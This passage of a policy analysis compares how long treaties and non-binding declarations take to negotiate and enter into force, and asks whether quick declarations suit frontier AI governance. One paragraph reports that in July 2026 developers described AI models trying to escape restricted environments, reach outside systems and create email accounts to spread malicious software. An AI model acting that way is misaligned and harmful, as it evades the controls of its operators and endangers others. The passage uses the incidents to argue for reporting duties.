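Other treaties use an opt-out amendment, which is milder than an adjustment because a state can still refuse it. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea adopted this method in 1974, after amendments to its predecessor had waited years for enough acceptances. A technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used the method to adopt a security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and the code was in force by July 2004. The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's binding rules on reporting and containing disease outbreaks, work in a similar way, but there an objection exempts only the state that makes it. Provisional application speeds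 up the original treaty rather than its amendments, by letting states apply it before it enters into force. Governments applied GATT provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, and the original agreement never entered into force. The method suits commitments that ministers can carry out under existing law, and a state can usually end provisional application more easily than leave a treaty.

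### The Pandemic Agreement

Covid-19 was a far larger shock than Chernobyl, killing millions of people and shutting down much of the world economy. In December 2021 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), meeting as the World Health Assembly, set up a body to negotiate an agreement on preventing and responding to pandemics. The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2024. The Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The process had taken nearly 42 months, about ten times as long as the IAEA's members took in 1986.

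WHO already existed and had long experience of drafting rules on disease, so governments did not have to create a forum. But the agreement covers much more than warning and assistance, including disease surveillance, research, technology transfer, supply chains and finance. Some of these subjects divided rich countries with large pharmaceutical industries from poorer ones that had waited longest for vaccines. About three times as many states could take part as in Vienna, and the United States left the talks in January 2025.

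The hardest dispute was over samples. Poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines and medicines in return for quickly sharing the viruses and genetic data that companies use to develop them. The agreement outlines this bargain and leaves the details to an annex on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits. It cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts that annex. In May 2025 the Assembly asked a working group to have the annex ready for the session of May 2026, so no state could sign or ratify the agreement for at least a year after its adoption.

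The agreement will then need 60 ratifications. In a committee vote the day before adoption, 124 states supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. If those 124 all signed on the opening day and each had a 10 per cent chance of ratifying in any year, the sixtieth ratification would take about 6.6 years on average. With a threshold of three, as in the nuclear conventions, the wait would be about three months. The 10 per cent rate may be too pessimistic for a health treaty, because WHO's tobacco convention received the 40 ratifications it needed within eighteen months of opening for signature in 2003. But even at twice that rate, the wait would be more than three years.

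WHO's members also revised the International Health Regulations after the pandemic, in parallel talks with many of the same delegates. The Assembly began that work in May 2022 and adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, almost a year before the Pandemic Agreement. The amendments added a new "pandemic emergency" level of alert and mostly built on duties that governments already had. They took effect on 19 September 2025 without requiring international ratification by any state. The United States rejected them in July 2025, which exempted it from the new rules but did not delay them for other states.

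## What the cases and larger datasets show about time

WHO's two pandemic texts are both binding, but one took a year and a half longer to negotiate than the other. Gaps that large within one legal form occur throughout the cases. The table lists the main texts from the quickest negotiation to the slowest. The start date for the Montreal Protocol negotiations is the first formal session, and the start date for the September 2026 appeal is inferred from public statements.

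| Text | Form | States taking part | Start | Adoption | Negotiating time | Ratification time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Non-binding | 20 and the European Commission | September 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 9 days or less | None | 21 countries a day later |
| Chernobyl notification convention | Treaty | 62 | 21 May 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 4 months | 1 month | In force, 136 parties |
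| Chernobyl assistance convention | Treaty | 62 | 21 May 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 4 months | 5 months | In force |
| Bletchley Declaration | Non-binding | 28 and the EU | 7 June 2023 | 1 November 2023 | 5 months | None | New text at each later summit |
| US-led declaration on military AI | Non-binding | About 30 | 16 February 2023 | November 2023 | 9 months | None | Nearly 60 endorsers by late 2024 |
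| Montreal Protocol | Treaty | Open to all | 1 December 1986 | 16 September 1987 | 9½ months | 15½ months | In force, tightened several times |
| OECD AI recommendation | Non-binding | 36 | May 2018 | 22 May 2019 | 12 months | None | Revised in 2023 and 2024 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Treaty | Nearly 60 delegations | June 2022 | 17 May 2024 | 23 months | Over 25 months so far | One of five ratifications |
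| UNESCO AI recommendation | Non-binding | 102 at the talks | November 2019 | November 2021 | 24 months | None | In use |
| Amended health regulations | Binding, opt-out | WHO members | May 2022 | 1 June 2024 | 24 months | None needed, in force after 16 months | In force, US opted out |
| Autonomous weapons: elements | Left open | CCW parties | November 2023 | 4 September 2026 | 34 months | Not applicable | Talks continue to 2028 |
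| Autonomous weapons: guiding principles | Non-binding | CCW parties | December 2016 | November 2019 | 35 months | None | Reaffirmed in 2021 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Treaty | WHO members | December 2021 | 20 May 2025 | 42 months | Not in force | Needs 60 ratifications |
| UN cyber norms | Non-binding | Expert groups | 2004 | 2015 | 11 years | None | Reaffirmed in 2021 |
| UN declaration on indigenous rights | Non-binding | 69 at the last working session | August 1985 | 13 September 2007 | 22 years | None | Adopted by 143 votes to 4 |

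### Before and after adoption

The eight non-binding texts have a median negotiating time of 18 months and the six binding ones a median of 16. With so few cases, the two-month difference is not meaningful, and the binding median rises to 23 months if the two Chernobyl conventions, which the same experts wrote in the same four weeks, count as one text. The medians also don't describe declarations or treaties in general, because the list deliberately includes quick and slow examples of each form.

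Form does predict what happens after adoption. All eight non-binding texts were complete on the day governments adopted or published them. The six binding texts took a median of about 33 months from the start of talks to entry into force, almost twice as long as the non-binding texts took from start to finish. Two of the six are still not in force, but both have already taken longer than the other four, so their entry into force won't change the median.

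### Parties, deadlines and objectors

Among the quicker non-binding texts, negotiations took longer when more states took part, from 20 countries in September 2026 to 28 at Bletchley, 36 at the OECD and 102 at UNESCO's talks. But 62 states negotiated the Chernobyl conventions in four months, while a similar number of delegations took 23 months to negotiate the AI convention. The low numbers of states are also partly due to hosts or initiators being free to publish a text without the states that objected.

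Governments met fixed deadlines when they had little reason to miss them. They finished on time for the Bletchley summit, the special session after Chernobyl and UNESCO's General Conference. They missed the deadlines of the end of 2004 for the declaration on indigenous peoples' rights and May 2024 for the Pandemic Agreement, both of which placed much greater demands on them.

The consensus rule has a similarly mixed record. The Chernobyl experts finished in under four weeks under this rule, but it has also kept the parties in Geneva from opening treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. The rule delays a text most when at least one government would prefer no text.

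The burden a text would place on governments at home fits most of the cases better than any of these explanations. Warning a neighbour about fallout demands little of a government, while recognising land claims may demand a great deal. But nobody measured these burdens in advance, and anyone who already knows that a negotiation was slow can find something large at stake in it. The Montreal Protocol also fits poorly, because it imposed real costs on industry and took less than ten months to negotiate.

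The texts with the highest stakes also tended to have many parties and a consensus rule, so separating these influences requires a larger sample than these fifteen cases.

### How long treaty negotiations last

Trade agreements are numerous enough for this kind of analysis. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, timed 88 regional agreements made between 1988 and 2009. Using news reports, they found that an average of 28 months passed between governments announcing that they would negotiate and announcing a deal.

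Their model estimates the chance that talks still under way will conclude at any given moment. By their coefficients, doubling the number of partners lowers that chance by about 36 per cent, and including countries from more than one region halves it. Eight countries from different regions would therefore conclude at about a fifth of the rate of two countries from the same region. Richer countries, and countries that trade more relative to the size of their economies, finished sooner. Neither population nor the partners' existing exports to each other made a measurable difference.

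The estimate for the number of partners is less robust than the others. It shrinks and loses statistical significance when the model also controls for whether the United States, the EU or another trade bloc took part.

Moser and Rose also point to the world trade rounds, which grew from six months among 23 participants in 1947 to 91 months among 123 in the Uruguay Round. But 38 countries finished the Torquay Round in seven months in 1951, while 26 countries needed 22 months for the Dillon Round a decade later. Later rounds also covered more subjects, so the number of countries can't fully explain why they took longer. The dates are uncertain too, since their shorter article, *Why do trade negotiations take so long*, reproduces a table that gives the Dillon Round only ten months.

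The domestic changes an agreement requires also affect how long negotiations take. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, a working paper on 198 trade negotiations since 1990, compared each new agreement with the commitments its members had accepted in earlier ones. Democracies generally concluded agreements faster than autocracies, but became reluctant when an agreement required them to go beyond their earlier commitments on about 19 per cent or more of its provisions. Services, investment, intellectual property and product standards caused the most difficulty.

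Lechner and Wüthrich's explanation is that voters cannot easily judge the effects of unfamiliar rules, so elected leaders hold out for exceptions. That would also fit the American position on companies in the AI convention talks. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, another study of trade talks, also associates deeper provisions with longer negotiation and ratification.

In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) directly tested Fearon's argument that lasting deals take longer to settle, using a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Governments bargained twice as long over agreements without an end date as over those that expired or were otherwise short-term. But governments may accept an end date more readily on minor subjects, which would have been quick to settle anyway. If end dates do shorten bargaining,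 negotiators can speed up treaty talks by adding one, but Bearce and colleagues point out that the agreement may be less durable.

The broadest dataset on treaty talks, from Gilligan and Simonelli's *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (2006), covers 170 agreements on several subjects and records how long the talks lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states negotiated. Simonelli's *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011) analysed 168 agreements, apparently from the same dataset. When an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks took longer on security agreements and less time on others. The nuclear accident conventions, which grew out of IAEA guidelines, fit the pattern for non-security agreements.

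### How long treaties wait

An undated table from Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group that works on intellectual property, gives the time from adoption to entry into force for most of 50 treaties. The median is 1.86 years for the 21 treaties that are not mainly about intellectual property and 3.56 years for the 29 that are.

The slower group needed fewer ratifications, a median of five compared with 20 for the others. The UN climate convention reached its 50 ratifications in under two years, while an agreement on classifying the images in trademarks took twelve years to reach five. A low threshold brings a treaty into force sooner only if enough governments care about the subject.

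The table's medians leave out four of the 50 treaties that had not entered into force when the group compiled it, which makes them somewhat too low. The table also gives 2009 instead of 1999 as the year the landmine treaty entered into force. Correcting the date lowers the mean for the 21 treaties from 3.42 to 2.89 years but barely changes their median, which falls from 1.86 to 1.81.

Environmental treaties seem to take longer to enter into force. In *Environmental ratification moves*, Mazzega found a median of 4.42 years from adoption for 49 of them. His list includes regional agreements, while Knowledge Ecology International's is mostly well-known global ones, so the choice of treaties may explain much of the difference.

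Mazzega also measured how long individual countries took to sign and ratify treaties. Half of all signatures came within 35 days of a treaty's adoption, but the median ratification came 5.11 years after it. Both figures count only countries that eventually signed or ratified. The median time to ratification was 328 days for the Paris Agreement on climate change and more than thirteen years for a convention on the use of international rivers.

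In a dataset of 255 environmental treaties that opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000, a country that had not yet joined a treaty had roughly a 2 per cent chance of ratifying it in each of the first four years. The chance fell to about 1 per cent a year after that, and to close to zero after sixteen years. The average treaty had 3 ratifications after one year, 8 after two and 17 after five.

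These are percentages of all the countries that could have joined, so they are not comparable with the 10 per cent per signatory assumed in the earlier calculations. However, they cast doubt on the assumption of a constant rate, which makes those calculations too optimistic for high thresholds. The average treaty in this group would have passed a threshold of five acceptances during its second year, but even after five years it would not have reached the twenty that a new protocol on autonomous weapons would need.

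Quick signature does not reliably lead to quick ratification. Elsig and Milewicz note in *The Politics of Treaty Signature* that a convention against the financing of terrorism had 42 signatories before the attacks of September 2001 and 131 three months later, but many of them took much longer to ratify. In their analysis of 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005, states with larger diplomatic missions to the UN signed sooner but did not ratify sooner. They suggest that diplomats who helped to write a text feel attached to it and urge their governments to sign, but have little influence over parliaments. If so, bringing more states into the drafting may win signatures, but it would not shorten the wait for ratification, which is the longest, and it may lengthen the talks.

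Bilateral treaties can also take years to enter into force. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found that 75.8 per cent of the bilateral investment treaties concluded between 1959 and 2005 had entered into force, and that the share reached 90 per cent or more ten years after signature. Ratification took from a few months to several years, and the date of entry into force depended on the slower country.

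In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2013) attribute the differences partly to domestic limits on what the executive can do alone and partly to governments' failure to foresee obstacles to ratification. In a summary of the study, *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification*, they count about 600 unratified investment treaties and report that governments signed more quickly but took longer to ratify after the Cold War.

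Trade deals with the United States can take longer to implement after signing than to negotiate. Apollo's *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* (2025), an investment firm's chart using Peterson Institute figures, reports an average of 18 months from launch to signing and 45 months from launch to implementation. The wait after signing therefore averaged 27 months, one and a half times as long as the talks. A 2011 draft of *Delayed Ratification* notes that agreements with Panama, Colombia and South Korea waited in Congress for years.

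*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of legal force, though it compares treaties only with one another. It covers 1976 to 2020. States were slower to join treaties that imposed a high degree of obligation, which supports the idea that governments hesitate to be bound. But they were quicker to join treaties that were precise and delegated more to third parties. Rivalry with another state also slowed them down.

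Vague wording may shorten the talks, as it seems to have done for the AI convention, but the finding on precision suggests it can also lengthen ratification, because a ministry can't easily tell a parliament what a vague clause will require. Disarmament treaties may be unusual, though, since a state that gives up weapons has a particular need to know exactly what its rivals are giving up.

### Treaties with nothing to compare them to

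These samples contain only treaties, so they can show why one treaty took longer than another, but not how much sooner governments would have finished if they had written a declaration instead. The ratification figures give a rough estimate of the time a declaration saves after adoption. For the multilateral treaties in these lists, the median wait was between about two and four and a half years. The samples contain no equivalent figure for time saved in bargaining.

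Most of the samples also leave out talks that failed. In *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations*, Konken and Lee (2020) count 19 failures in 61 American attempts to negotiate investment treaties and 20 in 63 Canadian attempts. The failed trade and investment talks in their study took 1,137 months in total.

Failed negotiations could add to the time spent per treaty. In a hypothetical case where the 42 successful American negotiations lasted 28 months each and the 19 failed ones lasted 24 months each before the governments gave up, the average successful negotiation would take 28 months, but the United States would have spent 39 months negotiating for every treaty it got.

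Failed negotiations can also make non-binding texts look quicker than they are. Konken and Lee report that where treaty talks failed, the United States signed 54 framework agreements, short declarative texts of three to five pages on average. A researcher who timed only the framework agreement would miss the months already spent on the treaty. Non-binding talks fail too, but the table of cases includes only texts that governments completed or agreed on, so it omits the UN's deadlocked cyber talks of 2017 and the Franco-German proposal on autonomous weapons.

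The cases offer only two rough pairs of texts, each on a single subject: the UNESCO and Council of Europe texts on AI, and the UN and ILO texts on indigenous peoples. Neither non-binding text took less time to negotiate than the treaty it is paired with, but the organisations, memberships and contents differed.

A fair study would begin with subjects on which governments considered an agreement, as Fearon recommended, and follow each one whether or not talks began. Lechner and Wüthrich found that countries are more likely to open trade talks with partners whose earlier agreements resemble their own, so the negotiations that take place are probably easier than average. Researchers would also have to match declarations and treaties by subject, membership and length, and keep failed and unfinished talks in the sample.

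They would also need many more cases. If declarations took half as long to negotiate as comparable treaties, and the chance of concluding stayed constant throughout the talks, a study with equal numbers of each form would need about 65 completed texts to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. If declarations took two-thirds as long, it would need about 190. The table of cases has 14 with a settled legal form.

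## Whether quick non-binding texts suit frontier AI

Whether declarations suit frontier AI depends not only on how quickly they can be negotiated, but also on how fast an agreement about the most capable models goes out of date and how soon after adoption it changes anyone's behavior. Even a study large enough to show that declarations take half as long to negotiate as treaties would therefore not settle the question.

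The usual argument for quick texts has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier AI changes within months.
2. Treaties take years.
3. Declarations take months.
4. Declarations therefore suit frontier AI better than treaties.

These premises are common in the press. *The limits of global AI control*, published by TRT World, contrasts AI systems that can change significantly in months with lawmaking that takes years, and warns that rules may be outdated before they apply. That warning concerns national legislation, which a single parliament can pass. The defence and technology adviser who wrote about cyber norms in The Indian Express similarly argued that a decade-long diplomatic process run by consensus cannot keep up with a technology that shifts every few months. However, the column recommends binding national laws, agreed capability thresholds and, for the most capable systems, international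 inspection, and does not conclude that declarations are the answer.

### How much AI changes during a negotiation

METR, an American research group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reported that the length at which models succeed half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Two later estimates fall between these figures. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks, using the length at which models succeed four times out of five. The AI company Anthropic gave a figure of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

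If task length doubles every four months, models that could do an hour's work when talks began could do about 2.4 hours' work after five months, which is how long the Bletchley Declaration took, and 64 hours' work after two years, which is how long UNESCO took. The table shows how many times longer the tasks become under each estimate of the pace.

| Length of the process | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
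|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (Bletchley Declaration) | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 months (OECD recommendation) | 17 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 24 months (UNESCO recommendation) | 290 | 64 | 13 |
| 33 months (median binding text, from first talks to entry into force) | 2,500 | 300 | 35 |

The table assumes a constant pace, which is not guaranteed. In May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The strongest models had already reached that level, so METR's chart cannot show whether the pace has held since. In March METR had corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. That correction is minor on this scale, equal to five to six weeks of progress if the doubling time is four months. The readings are also not fully independent, because the Institute used METR's measure and Anthropic sells the kind of product it was describing.

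More importantly, task length may not track what governments worry about. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, and a model that can complete programming tasks 64 times as long is not therefore 64 times as dangerous. But even at the slowest estimated rate, task length would grow thirteenfold in two years, so the premise that frontier AI changes within months still holds.

### Which parts of an agreement go out of date

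An agreement does not have to age as fast as the models. Suppose governments want to require tests before release for any model that can complete tasks ten times longer than the best current one can. The time before a model crosses that line is

doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

At a four-month doubling time, a model would pass the threshold about 13 months after talks began. Delegates who took two years to agree on the threshold would adopt it almost eleven months too late. To put it a year ahead of the models on the day of adoption, they would have to set it at 512 times the starting level, or between 48 and about 5,000 times under the slower and faster estimates of doubling time. For a declaration that took five months, the same lead would require a threshold of 19 times the starting level, with a range of 6 to 56. Negotiators could reasonably argue over the narrower range,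 but the wider one would give them almost no guidance.

The argument for speed works well for technical thresholds, but the quick texts have not contained any, and later summits dropped the work on them that ministers had begun at Seoul. The Bletchley participants instead recorded a shared worry about cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control, which was as current in 2026 as in 2023. A treaty with the same general language would have stayed current just as long.

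Duties to act should last longer than capability thresholds, because they refer to events or places. Governments still rely on the 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents, although reactors have changed since then. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* (Lee, 2026), a law professor in Seoul recalls that in July 2026 leading developers described models that had tried to escape restricted environments, access outside systems or create email accounts to spread malicious software. Governments could have agreed in 2023 to report any serious attempt by an AI system to get round its operators' controls, and that duty would have covered these incidents, even though nobody knew then which models would cause them.

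Writers in Just Security note that the International Court of Justice applies the prohibition on the use of force and the laws of war to all weapons, whatever the technology, and that lawyers adapt most general rules to new developments by interpretation. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that governments can constrain how developers build and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Such rules do not depend on how capable the next model is.

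Duties can still become hard to carry out. The Indian Express columnist would base inspections on monitoring computing power, which requires knowing where large numbers of advanced chips are. If developers come to need fewer chips, or spread the work across many locations, inspectors will visit the wrong sites. The columnist also points out that companies and developers across Asia, Africa and Latin America already build on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, so a system that governs only Western developers would miss them.

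A treaty duty to report AI incidents would depend on domestic legislation that several important countries lack, because a government can report only what its own law makes companies disclose. In 1986 governments promised to report accidents at nuclear reactors that they ran or licensed. AI incidents happen mostly inside private companies, which control most of the information about what their systems can do and how they fail, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House.

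### Would a frontier AI treaty take years?

UN diplomats have reason to expect slow talks. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told a summit in Geneva in July 2026 that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Lee also expects that any eventual global agreement could take years.

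An agreement on frontier AI does not need 193 states at the start. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, says the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent. A treaty between Washington and Beijing alone would cover about 90 per cent of that capacity. Small treaties can also move faster than large ones. After the United States and Russia signed their arms treaty in 2002, both legislatures approved it within a year, though a year is long enough for three doublings.

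The main obstacle is that neither the United States nor China wants such a treaty at present. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States can regulate its own companies whenever it chooses, so it gains nothing by binding itself to an international agreement. They also argue that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A declaration avoids these objections only because it leaves out the inspections and limits that cause them.

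The premise that declarations take months also depends on who takes part. The cyber norms took eleven years, and the Indian Express columnist concludes from them that governments can agree on norms by consensus only when the main rivals take part. The quickest AI text, the appeal of September 2026, left out both the United States and China, so the signatories' countries together have at most about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. The Bletchley Declaration is the best evidence for the premise, because the United States and China both joined it within five months, but the text gave them nothing new to do.

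### Adopted quickly, followed slowly

A declaration is complete when governments adopt it, but companies and ministries still have to act on it. The G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023 as part of its Hiroshima process. In February 2026 Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, said that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports under the code, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). That is slow progress when the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, and the figure does not measure changes in how companies develop their models.

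Companies have responded better to a non-binding text when a law backs it. Wilkinson and colleagues note that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how to meet their obligations under the AI Act. They still consider the code vulnerable to political pressure because it is non-binding. But governments also postpone binding rules. In July 2026 the EU put off the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA*. Some of the Act's main duties will therefore apply four years after it entered into force in August 2024.

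Quick adoption may also mean that a text requires very little. A columnist in Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race* described the New Delhi Declaration as language that dozens of countries could sign "without changing a thing". Fearon's model predicts this, since governments have no reason to bargain hard over a promise that requires nothing of them. The columnist's judgement is harsh and was made within days of the summit, but the record on thresholds supports it. Miailhe reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set their own thresholds for extra caution, with no common benchmark, and that they shift them as competition intensifies, even though governments had taken up common thresholds at Seoul more than two years earlier.

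The summits began as a quick response to a fast-moving subject, but they have also become less frequent. About seven months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, nine between Seoul and Paris, and twelve between Paris and New Delhi. The next is due in Geneva in June 2027, sixteen months after New Delhi, so the summits are now less frequent than meetings of the OECD's Council or of the parties to many treaties. At a four-month doubling, AI would go through four doublings between New Delhi and Geneva. Each new host has so far negotiated a new text instead of revising the previous one.

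Critics also fear that governments use declarations to put off treaty talks, but the evidence for this is thin. The clearest AI case is evidence against it, since the Council of Europe negotiated its convention while many of the same governments were adopting the UNESCO recommendation and the Bletchley Declaration. The main delay came from the EU waiting to settle its own binding law. Governments have not opened treaty talks on frontier AI, and there is no way to tell whether they would have without the summits. In the invented example earlier, adopting a declaration first was no longer worthwhile once it delayed the treaty by a little over two years. By November 2026, frontier AI governance had already been through three years of summits.

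### What early texts can prepare

Defenders of early non-binding texts do not expect them to change behaviour at once. Miailhe argues that governments must agree on what they are talking about before they can decide what to do, and that nobody should judge a UN meeting by whether it produces a binding agreement. His example is the 1985 ozone convention, which gave governments common definitions and a forum for comparing data before the discovery of the ozone hole made them want binding limits.

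The example supports part of his case, but the ozone convention was itself a treaty, so it shows the value of starting with general terms, not of starting with a non-binding text. The IAEA's 1985 guidelines, which drafters turned into a treaty after Chernobyl, are a better precedent for declarations. Both examples depended on clear evidence arriving soon after the first text. In July 2026, scientists on the UN's AI panel warned that the evidence governments are waiting for might arrive too late to use, according to Stokel-Walker's article that month. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reported that participants in that summer's AI meetings wanted more data on how AI systems behave in real use, but acknowledged that timing would make it hard to collect.

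Governments have done some of the preparation for a binding agreement. Miailhe lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore as members of a network of AI safety institutes that Britain now manages. Governments created the first of these institutes around the Bletchley summit, and the institutes' staff could later test models under a binding agreement. El Espectador's columnist finds that the OECD, UNESCO, G7 and Council of Europe texts use different language but increasingly cover the same subjects, and asks whether customary law might be forming. Customary law requires states to act consistently because they believe the law obliges them to, and few governments have done that on AI.

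Shared terms can also come from outside governments. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, is one of the lawyers who formed the Oxford Process during the Covid-19 pandemic. Official talks on cyber norms were "all stalemated", he said, so the group wrote statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations against hospitals, elections and infrastructure. More than 100 specialists signed each one, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, and the group plans to address AI. This method avoids diplomatic bargaining, but no government has to accept the result.

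### What the proposals assume about time

Koh takes a more urgent line on AI in a piece with Beatrice Walton, published on 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that the warnings from technology leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. This presupposes that lawyers who start now can still finish in time to matter. But an early start alone is not enough. A guest in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* recalled that a UN special rapporteur raised the question of autonomous weapons in 2013, years before chatbots made AI a subject for summits. Governments still have no treaty on these weapons.

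Wilkinson and colleagues assume that political will arrives suddenly and does not last. They think binding coordination is close to impossible under present conditions, and that better summits or clearer principles will not change this. A severe AI failure might change it by making inaction more harmful. In Fearon's example, each state loses 5 a year without an agreement, and the average delay is one year. By his formula, if a crisis raised the loss to 20 a year, the average delay would fall to three months.

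They think a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when nobody can deny the harm, when it affects all the major powers alike, and when trusted experts and working institutions already exist. Covid-19 was urgent and global, but governments disputed its origin, distrusted experts and blamed one another. The AI incidents of July 2026 were a smaller test. They did not harm the major powers alike, and the governments responded in September with an appeal, a voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing, but no treaty.

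Because the opening may close quickly, Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to write treaty drafts in advance. Their model is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol on hydrofluorocarbons, for which American officials had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to agree. Each draft should set its scope and main duties, come in modules that governments can fit to the crisis, allow amendments, and leave enforcement and burden-sharing until later. This moves years of drafting out of the negotiation, but a draft on AI would go out of date faster than one on chemicals. If capabilities doubled every four months, a capability threshold written two years before a crisis would be out of date by a factor of 64, so drafters would have to write the duties in advance and leave the numbers blank.

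The Trump administration's objections to binding international control of AI are partly about time. At the Security Council in September 2026, Michael Kratsios rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express, as he had done in similar terms in New Delhi. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah explains in Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* that Washington fears binding limits would weaken American firms while China advances under different rules. Some leaders also suspect that the largest companies want early regulation to entrench their dominance. On this view, a lost year of development does more harm than a year without international rules, and a government can add domestic rules when it needs them. Ohemeng-Boamah replies that mutual mistrust makes verified common standards more necessary.

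While the American refusal lasts, governments are choosing between a non-binding text and no text that includes the United States. This is probably the best argument for quick texts on frontier AI, and it doesn't depend on how fast the technology moves. Washington did agree to the hotline with Beijing, which Lee regards as the minimum that governments can share while wider rules take years. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), published in December, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but only if the United States and China take part. That leaves Britain about a year to persuade both governments, and with a doubling time of four months, the models would advance eightfold in that year.

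Other countries could act without waiting for the United States. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members admit companies to their markets only if they accept testing before release and independent audits. They expect these governments to prepare a joint agenda for the Geneva summit in June 2027. The plan assumes that countries can pass laws quickly and that companies will not delay releases in those markets. It also moves the delay from ratifying a treaty to passing similar laws in many parliaments.

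A treaty could also keep its general duties fixed and put technical thresholds in annexes that the parties can revise quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues' modular drafts come close to this, as do the rolling standards and quicker amendments that the TRT World writer recommends for national law. Governments accepted such a procedure in the Montreal Protocol, but its adjustments took effect about nine months after each vote. At the current pace, AI models could handle tasks almost five times longer after nine months. An annex on frontier AI would need a much shorter procedure, perhaps one that lets a technical body change thresholds within weeks, but governments may hesitate to accept limits they have not seen.

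*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of existing initiatives, recommends a conditional treaty. Some campaigners prefer to start with prohibitions. In September 2025 supporters of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations, asked governments to agree on limits that no one may cross. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* outlines their timetable, in which governments define the lines, scientists develop standards for checking them, international forums endorse them by 2026 and a binding treaty follows. Neither the New Delhi Declaration nor the September 2026 appeal contains an agreed list of such lines, so the timetable has probably slipped at the stage that needed only a political text.

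The most demanding proposal is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people and fully autonomous. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, argues that researchers have no way in sight to control such systems, that capabilities are growing much faster than the understanding of them, and that little time is left to act. A declaration would be a poor substitute for this treaty, because a government that stopped its own companies would want assurance that its rivals had stopped theirs.

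A permanent ban would not need regular updating, but negotiators would still have to define a stopping point below superintelligence, which would be a technical threshold like any other. They would also be bargaining over terms meant to be permanent, which Fearon expects to take the longest to negotiate. Supporters of the ban therefore assume that governments will come to see the danger as too great to justify holding out for better terms.
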